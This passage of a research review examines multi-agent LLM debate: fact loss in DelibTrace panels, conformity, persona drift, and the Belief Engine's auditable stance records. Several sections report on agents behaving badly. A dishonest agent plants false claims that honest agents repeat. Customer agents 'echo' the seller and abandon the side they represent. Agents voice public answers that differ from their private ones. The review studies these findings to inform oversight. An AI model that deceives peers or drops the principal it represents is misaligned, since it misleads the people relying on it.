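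If three of ten facts remain and none are added, retention is 0.3. A whole panel cannot add facts, because its agents together start with every fact on the list, so panel retention is the share of facts that at least one agent still mentions.

The researchers also calculate retention for each agent separately, but that score is harder to interpret because learning a fact lowers it. In a published case about a plan to stop reminding a boyfriend to renew his passport, one agent started with six facts and ended by mentioning three, one of which it had learned from other agents. Two facts are in both sets and seven are in at least one, so its retention is 2/7, or 0.29. On an average ethical case, an agent that kept its six facts and learned the other six would fall from 1 to 0.5, so the panel scores are a better measure of loss.

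Stance entropy measures how evenly a panel is divided. If p is the share of agents that hold a position, then:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

A panel of five that is split 3–2 has an entropy of −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or 0.67. A 4–1 split gives 0.50 and unanimity gives 0. Entropy does not depend on which side is ahead, so a panel that goes from 3–2 in favour to 3–2 against keeps the same entropy.

### How much the panels lost

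Before discussion, the panels mentioned almost all the critical facts. The table shows the share of those facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds.

| Model | Ethical cases: full | Ethical cases: tree | Ethical cases: chain | News: full | News: tree | News: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.465 | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.322 | 0.276 | 0.273 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.767 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.632 |
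| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.783 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

Retention was still falling at the end. On ethical cases in the full network, GPT-4.1's retention fell to 0.790 after one round, 0.601 after two and 0.465 after three. Gemini's fell to 0.929, 0.847 and 0.767.

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 72% of critical facts, comes from GPT-4.1 on the news issues. Qwen and Gemini lost between 22% and 38%. GPT-4.1 may have lost more simply because it writes less. When the researchers asked each model to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words per article, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

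Wan and colleagues also ran a no-peer control, in which agents revised their posts alone. On the news issues, the share of critical facts that GPT-4.1 agents retained fell by 19.2 percentage points in the control and by 67.8 points in the full network. Reading other agents' posts therefore accounts for most of the loss.

### Forgotten or left out?

A short summary can omit a fact that its writer still knows and has taken into account. Wan and colleagues asked the agents for a single paragraph each round and measured only what they wrote. An agent that also responds to several other posts has less room in that paragraph for its own facts. The no-peer control does not rule out this explanation, because its agents had nothing new to respond to. Varying the permitted length would show how much of the loss comes from lack of space.

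However, the researchers' prompts suggest that some facts did become unavailable. In later rounds, the prompt contains the agent's last post and the posts it can read from others, but not its original facts. Unless the software also kept the earlier conversation, an agent cannot use a fact that has disappeared from all those posts. Repeating the facts in every round could avoid this. Wan and colleagues propose a shared record of evidence for future systems but do not test one. They also did not ask the agents to list every relevant fact after the last round, which would have helped show what the agents could still recall.

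The facts that the panels kept were slightly more general than those they dropped. On a scale from 1 (concrete detail) to 5 (highly abstract), GPT-5 rated the kept facts 2.73 on average and the dropped facts 2.33. GPT-5 also judged that the facts a panel still mentioned would seriously mislead a reader in 31.0% of ethical cases and 33.9% of news issues after one round, and in 64.5% and 58.4% after three rounds. These rates have no baseline, such as a careful person's summary of the same length, so it is unclear how often GPT-5 would also call ordinary summaries misleading.

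The loss of facts might also lead to worse decisions. The researchers selected ethical cases on which people agreed and which a single model answered correctly from the full text. After discussion, the panel's majority was wrong in 19.2% of them. The panel could not have done better than the single model, which had answered all of these cases correctly. The researchers also assigned the agents' positions, so some agents probably started with the wrong answer. The errors may therefore have had causes other than missing facts.

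#### Reliance on GPT-5

GPT-5 wrote the list of facts, labeled some as critical, and judged which facts each post contained. Three people checked parts of this work. When shown two facts and asked which was critical, they matched GPT-5's labels 76.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They also found that the agents' posts expressed the assigned facts 90% of the time and the assigned positions 98% of the time.

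Wan and colleagues do not report a similar check of GPT-5's judgments about later posts, where paraphrases and partial mentions make the task harder. GPT-5 had instructions to accept paraphrases but reject any fact that a post supported only partly. If a post says "his passport expired long ago", GPT-5 might therefore count the fact that it expired in May 2018 as missing, although the date may not matter to the argument. This strictness probably affects the size of the measured loss more than it affects the comparison with agents working alone, since GPT-5 judged both in the same way.

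Another weakness is that the stance labels couldn't record uncertainty. Agents could express it, but GPT-5 had to label every post "yes" or "no". In the passport case, the agent that first argued that the author was wrong ended up "more in the middle", though it still slightly preferred one last warning. The researchers count this as a reversal. Some of the measured agreement may therefore consist of hedged views that received the same label.

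### Comparisons with human groups

Wan and colleagues report that agent discussions had much lower stance entropy than real-world social discussions. They show this in a single chart and do not explain in the text how they matched the two kinds of discussion. A fair comparison would need groups of people and agents that start with the same split of opinion on the same question. The next section describes one source of human opinion data, the DEBATE dataset.

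Groups of people also fail to pool what they know. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", in which the facts that everyone has point to a poor choice and the facts held by individual members reveal a better one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups talked much more about shared facts than unshared ones and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had the full information. The agents in DelibTrace fail differently, because they mention nearly all their facts in their first posts and drop them later. But the human results are a reason not to assume that only language models lose information.

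### The pull of the base model

If a panel's members all run on one model, their final position may reflect that model's leaning more than their discussion. Wan and colleagues tested this by giving the same model the full text and asking it the question directly. The panel's final majority matched the direct answer 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, the network and the type of issue.

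The paper interprets the match between the panels' answers and the model's direct answer as a pull towards the model's prior tendency. However, the model had read all the evidence before it answered directly. If the evidence favours one side, a panel that combined its facts well would also tend to agree with the direct answer. A high match rate could therefore be a sign of good deliberation.

An older experiment separates the two explanations better, because it changed the model's leaning and kept the agents' instructions the same. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents with individual life stories. The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and rated how serious each problem was from 0 to 10 before the debate and after every round. The ratings stayed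 out of the conversation, so they could not influence later replies.

Some debates included a third agent with the instruction "You are an American" and no assigned politics. Its ratings stayed about the same, and the partisan agents moved towards them. This agent leaned towards the Democratic view on every topic except immigration, so the Republican agents moved furthest. The partisans drifted in the same direction without the third agent, so its persuasion alone doesn't explain the shift.

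Even two Republican agents became more moderate when they talked to each other. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with a study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England, where discussion among people of the same party increased polarisation.

They then fine-tuned the small model Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers that it had written as a partisan agent. After training on Republican answers, all the agents shifted towards Republican positions, although their life stories had not changed. In one version, the neutral agent's final rating of racism fell from 8.4 to 2.5. This is good evidence that the model's leaning affects what its personas say, but it does not show that debate causes the drift, because no agent rated the topics repeatedly without a partner. The ADHD experiments showed that a persona can also fade over a long conversation with a neutral partner.

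The models in that study are now old, but DelibTrace's design may allow a similar drift because the prompt for later rounds does not repeat an agent's assigned answer. The agent's previous post is the only indication of which side it was assigned.

### Agents that give up their position or role

Agreement can also come from pressure on the minority. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, put GPT-3.5 agents with different nationalities into groups of five to discuss international relations. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. The paper also measures disagreement by entropy, but uses base-2 logarithms, so a 3–2 split scores 0.97 instead of 0.67.

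In debates that started with a 4–1 split, 46% of the lone dissenters later changed their private answer, and 88% of those who changed adopted the group's answer. Having an ally made little difference, as 44% of the minority changed in groups split 3–2. In classic experiments with people, by contrast, a single ally greatly reduces the pressure to conform.

Some of these changes would have happened without any pressure. Even in groups that started unanimous, 14.5% of agents changed their answer, and the rate on disputed questions could be higher.

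Baltaji and colleagues also found that 1.1% of final answers in the debates matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything anyone had said. In collaborative discussions, about one message in 200 came from an agent that claimed a nationality other than its own.

An agent may go along with the group in public while giving a different answer in private. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent gives a private estimate and a public answer in every round, and decides whether to share one of its documents. A gap between the estimate and the public answer would reveal disagreement that a count of public positions misses. But the private estimate is also only a stated position, and the prompt suggests that the two might differ.

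#### Taking over the partner's role

An agent may also abandon its role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or business supplies. In one conversation, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel, which the researchers call echoing, and proposed a package that the hotel agent accepted. Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model, and customer agents echoed more often than seller agents.

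Unlike the agents in DelibTrace, these agents had their role and goals in a system prompt throughout the conversation, so missing instructions do not explain the echoing. Telling them to represent only the customer's interests reduced echoing in some models but did not eliminate it. Echoing was only slightly less common when the models reasoned before answering (32.8%) than when they did not (37.7%). It began at turn 7.6 on average.

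A developer who counted completed sales would miss the echoing. About 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, and the researchers checked only those conversations for echoing.

GPT-4o judged the conversations and agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. An error rate of about 9% matters little for a model that echoes 70% of the time, but it makes a measured rate of 5% very uncertain.

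The most successful remedy lowered echoing to about 9% by requiring each reply to contain a short statement of the agent's role, followed by the message. The researchers tested it only on GPT and Claude models, because Gemini models had trouble combining this format with tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rates in the main experiment, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the overall averages.

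### Personas and the range of opinions

If agents converge because their roles are described too briefly, more detailed descriptions might preserve their differences. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested this with seven models and 100 questions that real users had asked chatbots about topics such as religion, gender politics and the economy. The study described the same 20 people at four levels of detail: a one-sentence occupation, basic demographic facts, a profile of about 60 words, and a biography of about 150 words. A fifth condition had no persona.

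Another model extracted the separate opinions from each response. Yao then measured how much these opinions differed in meaning and grouped similar ones into categories.

In most models, the one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain in diversity. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and in three models it made the opinions less varied. The biography restored some of the lost diversity. Raising the temperature or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

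Yao also compared single answers, three-round interviews with each persona alone, and three-round discussions among five personas. The table shows how much the full biographies increased two measures of diversity compared with no persona.

| Format | Average distance between opinions | Number of opinion categories |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | +13.6% | +46% |
| Interview alone | +11.5% | +82% |
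| Group discussion | +11.9% | +15% |

The personas spread opinions by about the same amount in every format, but added far fewer new categories in group discussions. This fits the convergence in DelibTrace, though the comparison is not exact because the interviews used 20 personas and the discussions five, and because the interviewer asked for further thoughts, which invites new opinions.

Discussions also produced opinions that the interviews did not. After allowing for chance differences, about half the categories of opinion in each format were missing from the other, so Yao recommends using both. None of these measures shows whether the range of opinions and their frequencies resemble those in a real population.

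Wan and colleagues tried a different kind of persona, which told agents to argue either open-mindedly or stubbornly. Stubborn panels kept much more of their disagreement but retained about as many facts as the others. Agents can therefore lose facts without converging, and an instruction that preserves minority positions may not preserve the evidence behind them.

### Mixing model families

Models from different developers have different tendencies, so a panel that mixes them might retain more facts. Wan and colleagues compared two panels on the news issues. A panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 0.598 of the critical facts, while one of three GPT models retained 0.357.

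The researchers conclude that mixing model families slows the loss of facts, but most of the difference may come from which models were in the panel. In the full network, panels made up only of GPT-4.1, Gemini or Qwen scored 0.322, 0.648 and 0.715 for fact retention, an average of 0.562. The mixed panel scored only slightly above this average, and below the Gemini and Qwen panels. A developer who wanted to preserve facts would have done better to choose a model that writes fuller posts than to mix families.

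### One dishonest participant

An agent that makes a false claim may have more influence when the other agents have stopped mentioning the facts that contradict the claim. Wan and colleagues tested this on the news issues by adding one dishonest agent to panels of honest GPT-4.1 agents, which had true but incomplete facts. In the full network, 58.9% of the panels' final outputs contained the false claim, and 37.4% of the honest agents repeated it. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these claims as false when given the whole article.

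False claims that entered the discussion early were gone by the end in only 12.6% of cases. But GPT-5 counted any post that contained or supported the claim, even partly, so some of these posts may have mentioned the claim to question it.

Panels retained only 19.3% of the critical facts when a dishonest agent took part. The paper compares this with 46.5% without one, but that figure is for ethical cases. The comparable figure, for news issues, is 32.2%, so the dishonest agent is associated with a further loss of about 13 percentage points, not 27. The experiment also does not show that missing facts made the panels vulnerable to the dishonest agent, because it had no condition in which the honest agents kept their facts in view.

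A mixed panel can offer some protection, at least on questions with right answers. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) studied panels of three agents on maths and science problems in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. They started with three copies of Llama 3.1 70B and replaced one with GPT-OSS-120B, which was either honest or dishonest. The table shows how the honest agents changed their answers in the first round on difficult maths problems, and their final accuracy. A harmful change is any change to a wrong answer, even from another wrong answer.

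| Third agent | Answers changed | Harmful share of changes | Harmful changes as a share of all answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 11.0% | 42% |
| Honest GPT-OSS | 42.2% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Dishonest GPT-OSS | 44.2% | 90.0% | 39.8% | 22% |

Harmful changes rose from 11% of all answers with another Llama to about 40% with the dishonest agent, because the agents changed their answers far more often. Nilayam and colleagues focus on the share of changes that were harmful, which was nearly the same in both cases (89.1% with another Llama and 90.0% with the dishonest agent).

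The choice of measure also affects whether an outside model is worth the risk. The researchers calculate a break-even point, the chance of dishonesty at which the expected harm cancels the expected benefit:

break-even = benefit of an honest agent / (benefit of an honest agent + harm from a dishonest one)

Measured by the harmful share of changes, the break-even chance that an outsider is dishonest is 53.9/(53.9 + 0.9), or 98%, so almost any outsider would be worth adding. Measured by final accuracy, the honest agent adds 29 points and the dishonest one removes 20, so the break-even chance is 29/(29 + 20), or 59%. The true break-even chance is probably lower, because the 71% accuracy with the honest agent appears to include GPT-OSS's own answers. But even if GPT-OSS got every problem right, the two Llama agents would have averaged about 57%, well above the original 42%.

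Nilayam and colleagues also tested panels that contained a dishonest Llama. On problems where all the honest agents started with the right answer, at least one ended with a wrong answer 30.8% of the time. Replacing one honest Llama with an honest GPT-OSS lowered this to 6.1%. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the rate fell from 9.1% to 5.4%.

These rates also include the new agent, so part of the improvement may come from GPT-OSS keeping its correct answers more often than the model it replaced. Its skill at maths may matter more than its coming from a different family, and the experiment did not include an equally strong model from the same family. An honest agent can also prove a maths answer by showing its working, but on a contested issue it would have to rely on facts, which the panel in DelibTrace often stopped mentioning.

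## The Belief Engine, which records why a position moved

Suppose an agent argues for compulsory voting at the start of a debate and sounds lukewarm about it 15 rounds later. It may have accepted an argument about personal freedom, lost its role, as the customer agents did when they began to talk like sellers, or echoed its partner's last message. The transcript could look much the same in each case. A single prompt can raise the same doubt. Kaur (2025) found in *Echoes of Agreement* that models shifted towards the argument in the prompt, whether it supported or opposed the proposition.

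Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) respond in *Belief Engine* by moving the agent's position out of the language model and into a separate program. The program stores the position on one proposition as a number, changes it only by a published formula, and gives the model the position to express in its next reply. The researchers call the number a "belief", but they define it as a running total of evidence and do not claim that the model believes anything. They released the paper in May 2026 and have since revised the text and the software.

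Formulas for opinion change are much older than language models. In DeGroot's 1974 model, for example, each person repeatedly moves towards a weighted average of other people's opinions. Such models make every change explicit, but they start from numbers and do not specify how to turn a sentence in a conversation into a number. The Belief Engine uses language models for that step.

### From a message to a reply

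The program goes through five steps each time a message arrives:

1. **Extract the arguments.** A language model splits the message into separate claims and rewrites each one as a complete sentence. It accepts anecdotes, feelings and rhetorical questions as arguments, and ignores greetings and other filler.
2. **Judge them.** Each claim receives a direction (for or against the proposition) and a strength from 0 to 1. The strength comes from a language model or from a smaller classifier that learned from people's ratings. If a claim means nearly the same as an earlier one on the same side, only the stronger of the two counts.
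3. **Store them.** The program keeps a record of each claim with its direction, strength and source, and marks it as active or archived. Archived claims no longer affect the position, but a researcher can still inspect them.
4. **Update the position.** The formula turns the active claims into a number between −1 (fully against) and +1 (fully in favour).
5. **Write the reply.** The program converts the number into one of ten instructions about how strongly to argue. It also selects the strongest active claims from each side, in proportion to how many each side has. The model writes its reply from these and the recent messages.

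An agent can therefore remember an argument without changing its position in response, which is hard to arrange when the conversation is its only memory.

### The update rule

Before the debate, researchers give the agent some seed arguments, which establish its opening position. The program then calculates:

L = Σ pᵢ × ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)

S = 2 / (1 + exp(−L)) − 1

The sum covers every active argument i. The direction pᵢ is +1 if the argument supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, and sᵢ is the argument's strength. The weight γᵢ is the prior anchoring *a* for a seed argument and the evidence uptake *u* for any later argument. L is the total evidence in log-odds, and S is the stance.

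The rule is easier to follow in ordinary odds, which start at 1. A supporting argument multiplies the odds by 1 + sγ, an opposing argument divides them by the same amount, and the stance is (odds − 1)/(odds + 1). The table shows an agent with an anchoring of 0.7 that starts with two supporting seed arguments of strength 0.8 and then receives one opposing argument of strength 0.9.

| Active arguments | Odds | Stance |
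|---|---|---|
| Two seeds | 1.56 × 1.56 = 2.43 | 0.42 |
| Two seeds and the opposing argument, uptake 0.4 | 2.43 / 1.36 = 1.79 | 0.28 |
| Two seeds and the opposing argument, uptake 1.0 | 2.43 / 1.90 = 1.28 | 0.12 |

It would take three different opposing arguments of this strength to turn the agent against the proposition at an uptake of 0.4, and two at an uptake of 1.0.

A later argument changes L by the same amount whatever the anchoring is, even though the name "anchoring" suggests resistance to persuasion. A high value only starts the agent further from zero, so it has further to move. To represent a person who holds a mild opinion firmly, a researcher would have to lower the uptake, which would also make the agent less responsive to arguments on its own side.

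The agent's own statements also count as later arguments unless they repeat something it has already said, so an agent can strengthen its position by stating new reasons for it. An earlier paper on the system, also called *Belief Engine*, describes another control, which weights arguments asymmetrically. The newer paper calls its version confirmation bias and sets it to zero in the debates it reports between agents. Unlike many people, those agents therefore give an argument against their position the same weight as an equally strong argument for it.

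### What an auditor could read from the records

Suppose the agent in the example is debating compulsory voting at an uptake of 0.4. Its stored records might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Direction | Strength | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High turnout makes governments more representative | Seed | For | 0.8 | Active |
| Voting is a duty that citizens owe one another | Seed | For | 0.8 | Active |
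| People should be free not to vote | Opponent | Against | 0.9 | Active |
| Nobody should have to vote against their will | Opponent | Against | 0.7 | Archived |

An auditor could recalculate the stance of 0.28 from the three active records. Deleting the third would return the stance to 0.42, so the opponent's argument about freedom accounts for the whole fall. The fourth record shows that the opponent repeated the argument and that the program did not count the repetition, which would have lowered the stance to 0.17.

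The records also help an auditor judge whether a change in the transcript reflects a change in the agent's stance. If the agent's replies become lukewarm while the stored stance stays at 0.42, no accepted argument can explain the change, and the auditor should look for a lost role, echoing or some other effect of the prompt.

Errors also become easier to find. Yang and colleagues tested the extraction step on 100 short texts, each containing one argument. The extractor found at least one claim in 97 of them, and the strongest claim had the right direction in 94. However, it split 20 of the arguments into several claims, which can change the stance a great deal. If it had split the opponent's argument about freedom into two distinct claims of strength 0.9, the stance would have fallen to 0.14 instead of 0.28, almost as far as if the researcher had raised the uptake to 1.0.

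A separate study of 500 debates suggests that this worry applies in practice. It compared agents that stored each reason separately with agents that stored each message as one record. Separate storage reduced the final distance between the two debaters by 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 2, by far the largest effect of any component tested. The extractor found an average of 6.34 claims per message, so part of this effect may come from adding more terms to the sum. How finely a language model divides a message into claims may affect the result as much as uptake does, even though it isn't an obvious setting.

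This kind of audit also requires the program's stance to match its records. In an earlier version, when a stronger claim replaced a weaker one, the program switched the active record but did not update the stance. If an opposing claim of strength 0.9 replaced a similar one of strength 0.3, the active records would imply a stance of 0.28, but the program would keep using 0.37. The current version recalculates the stance from the active records every time.

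The final stance alone does not show how an agent reached it. Yang and colleagues took the arguments that 2,441 people had received in real discussions and searched, for each person, for two different settings that ended at the same stance. They found a pair for 958 people, and in 869 of those cases the two stances had differed by at least 0.20 at some earlier point. An auditor therefore needs a deliberation log to include the settings and the stance after each argument.

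### Whether the reply expresses the stored position

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model's replies reflect the stance stored for it. They took ten propositions, such as "We should subsidize journalism", and set the stance on each to 21 evenly spaced values from −1 to +1. GPT-4o-mini wrote three replies at each value, and GPT-5.4-mini scored all 630 replies on the same scale without seeing the assigned stance. The correlation between the assigned stance and the average score was 0.959, and for individual propositions it ranged from 0.934 to 0.970.

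The average error was 0.144, about as large as the effect of the opposing argument in the example at an uptake of 0.4. A reader who saw one reply before that argument and one after it could easily miss the change. Some changes may not affect the reply at all, because the model receives one of only ten instructions and a small change in position may not switch it to a different one.

The test also left out the conditions in which agents tend to drift. The model had no earlier conversation or retrieved arguments to compete with its instruction. The high correlation shows that a model can express an assigned stance at the start of a conversation, as judged by another model, but the test did not measure whether the stance would last through 15 rounds with a persuasive partner.

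### Changing uptake and anchoring

In the parameter sweeps, the researchers varied one setting at a time across debates. In each 15-round debate, an agent that favoured compulsory voting faced an opponent with fixed counterarguments, and the researchers ran each setting five times. With anchoring at 0.7, increasing uptake from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered GPT-4o-mini's final stance from +0.81 to −0.49. With uptake at 0.4, increasing anchoring from 0.2 to 1.0 raised it from −0.37 to +0.80.

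When the arguments are the same, the formula almost guarantees this order, so the sweeps mainly show that the other steps do not change it. The sweeps used the earlier version of the software. In the anchoring sweep, the agents with low anchoring began closer to neutral, which accounts for some of the final difference.

The choice of language model still affected where agents ended up. At the highest uptake, agents that ran on Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B finished at −0.96 and −0.99, compared with −0.49 for GPT-4o-mini. All three faced the same opponent under the same formula, so the difference probably comes from the agents' own arguments. A model's leaning can therefore still affect the stored position, though the auditor can see which arguments moved it.

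The settings can also produce recognisable characters, such as open-minded and stubborn agents. In debates about whether "we should adopt atheism", two open-minded agents (uptake 0.40, anchoring 0.20) narrowed the gap between their positions by an average of 1.29, while two stubborn agents (uptake 0.10, anchoring 0.80) narrowed it by 0.32.

#### The comparison with prompted agents

Yang and colleagues then compared the Belief Engine with two simpler kinds of agent. Both had instructions to revise their stated positions after each of their opponent's turns, and one could also retrieve stored arguments. The researchers ran ten debates for each method on each of five topics, 150 in total, all with GPT-5.4-mini. The debaters began at +0.75 and −0.75, a gap of 1.5. After 15 rounds, GPT-5.4-mini scored their final positions without information about which method had produced them.

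| Topic | Belief Engine | Prompt only | Prompt and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 0.17 | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| Journalism | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| Compulsory voting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Atheism | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.77 |
| Libertarianism | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Average final gap | 0.53 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

The Belief Engine had the smallest gap on every topic, though its margin varied widely. A test that treats each topic as one observation gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with only five topics. The same model wrote and scored the debates, so a judge from another model family might produce different gaps.

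The researchers point out that a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better debate. The gap is smaller partly because they set uptake to 0.2, and a lower uptake would have kept the debaters further apart. Anchoring played no part, because in these debates the program started from a fixed stance and did not add up the seed arguments. The comparison shows that the engine can produce more movement than self-revision prompts do, and that it keeps a record of that movement. Judging whether that amount of movement is realistic would require evidence about people.

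### The DEBATE dataset

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides the human discussions needed to study this question. Its dataset covers 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four, and 107 statements on which Americans disagree. Some of the statements are moral ("Euthanasia can be justified"), and others concern politics, science or religion.

Each participant first gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, from "certainly disagree" to "certainly agree", and explained it in writing. Over three rounds, they met each of the other group members once. In each round, both partners wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes. Afterwards, everyone privately gave their opinion again. The researchers therefore know everything each participant read from the others, which is rarely possible with discussions taken from social media.

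The dataset also allows a fair comparison between people and agents, because Chuang and colleagues gave each agent the demographic details and opening opinion of a real participant. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 points among people and by 0.34 points among agents that ran on Llama 3.1 8B. In one case, a participant who distrusted the mainstream news kept that view throughout, while the matching agent announced "a change of heart" and ended at the opposite end of the scale. Fine-tuning Llama on the human discussions reduced the agents' decline in standard deviation to 0.06 points.

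### Replaying what people read

Yang and colleagues used DEBATE to test the update rule without generating new conversation. They extracted the arguments from the posts and chat messages that each of 2,495 participants had received. They started the engine at that participant's first private opinion, added the arguments in order and compared the result with the participant's last private opinion. They used four-fifths of the discussion groups to choose the uptake and anchoring, and measured the error on the rest.

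To do this, they converted the six answers to the engine's scale. The three degrees of agreement became 0.24, 0.64 and 0.91, and the three degrees of disagreement became -0.24, -0.64 and -0.91. The table gives the root mean square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. The simple evidence score adds up the strengths of the arguments on each side and moves the person's opinion in proportion to the difference between the totals.

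| Participants | Number | Predicting no change | Simple evidence score | Belief Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.488 | 0.465 |
| Moved with the extracted arguments | 542 | 0.718 | 0.689 | 0.393 |
| Moved against them | 400 | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.658 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.006 |

Across all participants, the engine's error was only about 5% lower than the error from always predicting no change. The engine's error was nearly as large as the step from "lean disagree" to "lean agree". More than half the participants gave the same answer before and after, so a single setting for everyone has to suit both them and the people who changed their minds.

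#### Why the larger gains are not predictions

The error falls much further for the 542 people who moved with the arguments, from 0.718 to 0.393. But the researchers chose this group by looking at people's final opinions. If we tossed a coin for every participant who moved, with heads meaning "towards agreement", about half would have moved in the coin's direction. A rule that follows the coin would get the direction right every time for that half, but it would still be useless for predicting anyone's opinion in advance.

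Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They present the groups as a way to diagnose which movements the extracted arguments can account for, and don't claim to know beforehand which setting suits which person. To make predictions, they would need to assign people to groups using information available at the start, such as how certain each person was or how they justified their first opinion.

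The group sizes give a more direct measure of how much the arguments explain. Of the 942 people who moved and had received clearly more evidence on one side, 542 (58%) moved in the direction of that evidence, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Some of this excess may arise because people with extreme opinions can move in only one direction, and most of their partners are likely to argue for that direction.

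A similar effect may explain part of the engine's small overall gain. In the replay, anchoring multiplies the log-odds of a person's first opinion, so an anchoring of 0.5 turns "probably agree" from 0.64 into 0.36 before the person has read anything. For the people who moved against the arguments, the best uptake was close to zero, so the arguments had almost no weight. The error still fell from 0.737 to 0.658, and almost all of that improvement must come from rescaling the first opinion. Fitting the anchoring without the arguments would show how much of the gain for all participants comes from this rescaling.

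### Whose reasoning the record explains

The main objection to the Belief Engine is that its record is accurate because the program imposes the position. When the stance falls from 0.42 to 0.28, the formula fully explains the drop, but the stance is a number that the researchers' software calculated. The language model is then instructed to argue less strongly. On its own, the model might have dismissed the argument about freedom or changed sides completely, and the record would not show which.

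Yang and colleagues largely accept this. They describe the engine as a way to control simulations and warn against treating its trajectories as predictions of how people will change their minds. They also acknowledge that one number cannot represent someone who partly agrees, distrusts the speaker or has to trade one value against another.

The engine also still relies on models whose judgments are hard to explain, but it uses them to extract and classify claims. A record can show that the extractor found an opposing claim and that the classifier gave it a strength of 0.9, but not why either model made its decision. This is still an improvement on a bare transcript, because an auditor can correct a wrong direction or an implausible strength and recalculate the stance.

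The record is enough when a researcher wants to know what follows from a stated assumption. For example, they might ask whether a simulated citizens' assembly would still reach agreement if its members gave new arguments half as much weight. The researcher is then studying the formula, and the model only turns arguments into numbers and back into text. The record is also enough for a panel that votes with its stored stances, because the numbers the auditor checks decide the result.

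The record is not sufficient when people rely on what the model writes. If a council asks a panel of agents for advice and reads their final statements, a sentence may reflect the model's own leaning or the last message in the conversation, regardless of the stored stance. The record also cannot explain why an ordinary agent changed its answer. To learn that, researchers need the controls from the debate experiments, such as a matched run without peers. Asking the agent for its reasons is a poor substitute, since Batra and colleagues found that about half or more of the changes in their debates were predictable before the agent had written any reasons.

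Deleting an argument from the records has a similar limit. It shows exactly how the stored stance depends on that argument if everything else stays the same. But in a live debate, a different stance would have led to a different reply, and the opponent might then have made different arguments. Finding out what would have happened requires rerunning the debate from that point.

### Who decides what counts as a strong argument

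The classifier's rating of an argument's strength directly affects the agent's stance. If the classifier had rated the argument about freedom at 0.3 instead of 0.9, at an uptake of 1.0 the agent would have ended at 0.30 instead of 0.12. A researcher could check such ratings against the evidence on a question of fact, but on a moral question they depend on somebody's view of what a good argument is.

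In the Belief Engine, that view comes from paid online workers. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues collected 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics for *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) and had ten people rate each one. The raters were asked a yes-or-no question from *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019): whatever their own opinion, would they recommend the argument to a friend preparing a speech on that side? An argument's score is the share of raters who said yes, with more weight for raters who tended to agree with others.

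This question measures whether an argument would sound good in a speech, not whether it is true or should change anyone's mind. One argument with a top score states that racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor. An argument for student loans with a spelling mistake and barely any reasoning scored 0.05. These ratings are reasonable for a speechwriter, but a false statistic in a well-written sentence could also score highly.

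The raters agreed much more on whether an argument was for or against the topic (average Cohen's kappa of 0.83) than on whether it was good enough to recommend (0.12). When Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten raters into two groups of five, the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.42. A score of 0.9 therefore hides a good deal of disagreement, and giving more weight to raters who agree with others reduces the influence of a minority's standards.

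A different group of raters might also produce different scores. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists datasets that rely on undergraduates, crowd workers, or a mix of crowd workers and experts. None of these groups is an obvious choice to decide how much a religious argument should count in a debate about euthanasia.

Replacing the classifier with a language model changes the strengths assigned in the Belief Engine. The language model's strengths had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.089), compared with 0.720 for the classifier, which had learned from the same collection of ratings. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models with plain instructions rank the arguments in online debates, then compared their rankings with those from a formal theory of argument. The correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of the arguments and 0.11 for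 the second-longest quarter, so the length of an argument affected how well the models judged it.

The classifier that Yang and colleagues released takes only the text of a claim as input, not the proposition under debate, so its rating cannot reflect whether the claim is relevant. The extractor rewrites the claim before the classifier rates it. This may help a speaker who makes a good point clumsily, but it may also reduce a detailed account of caring for a dying parent to one general sentence.

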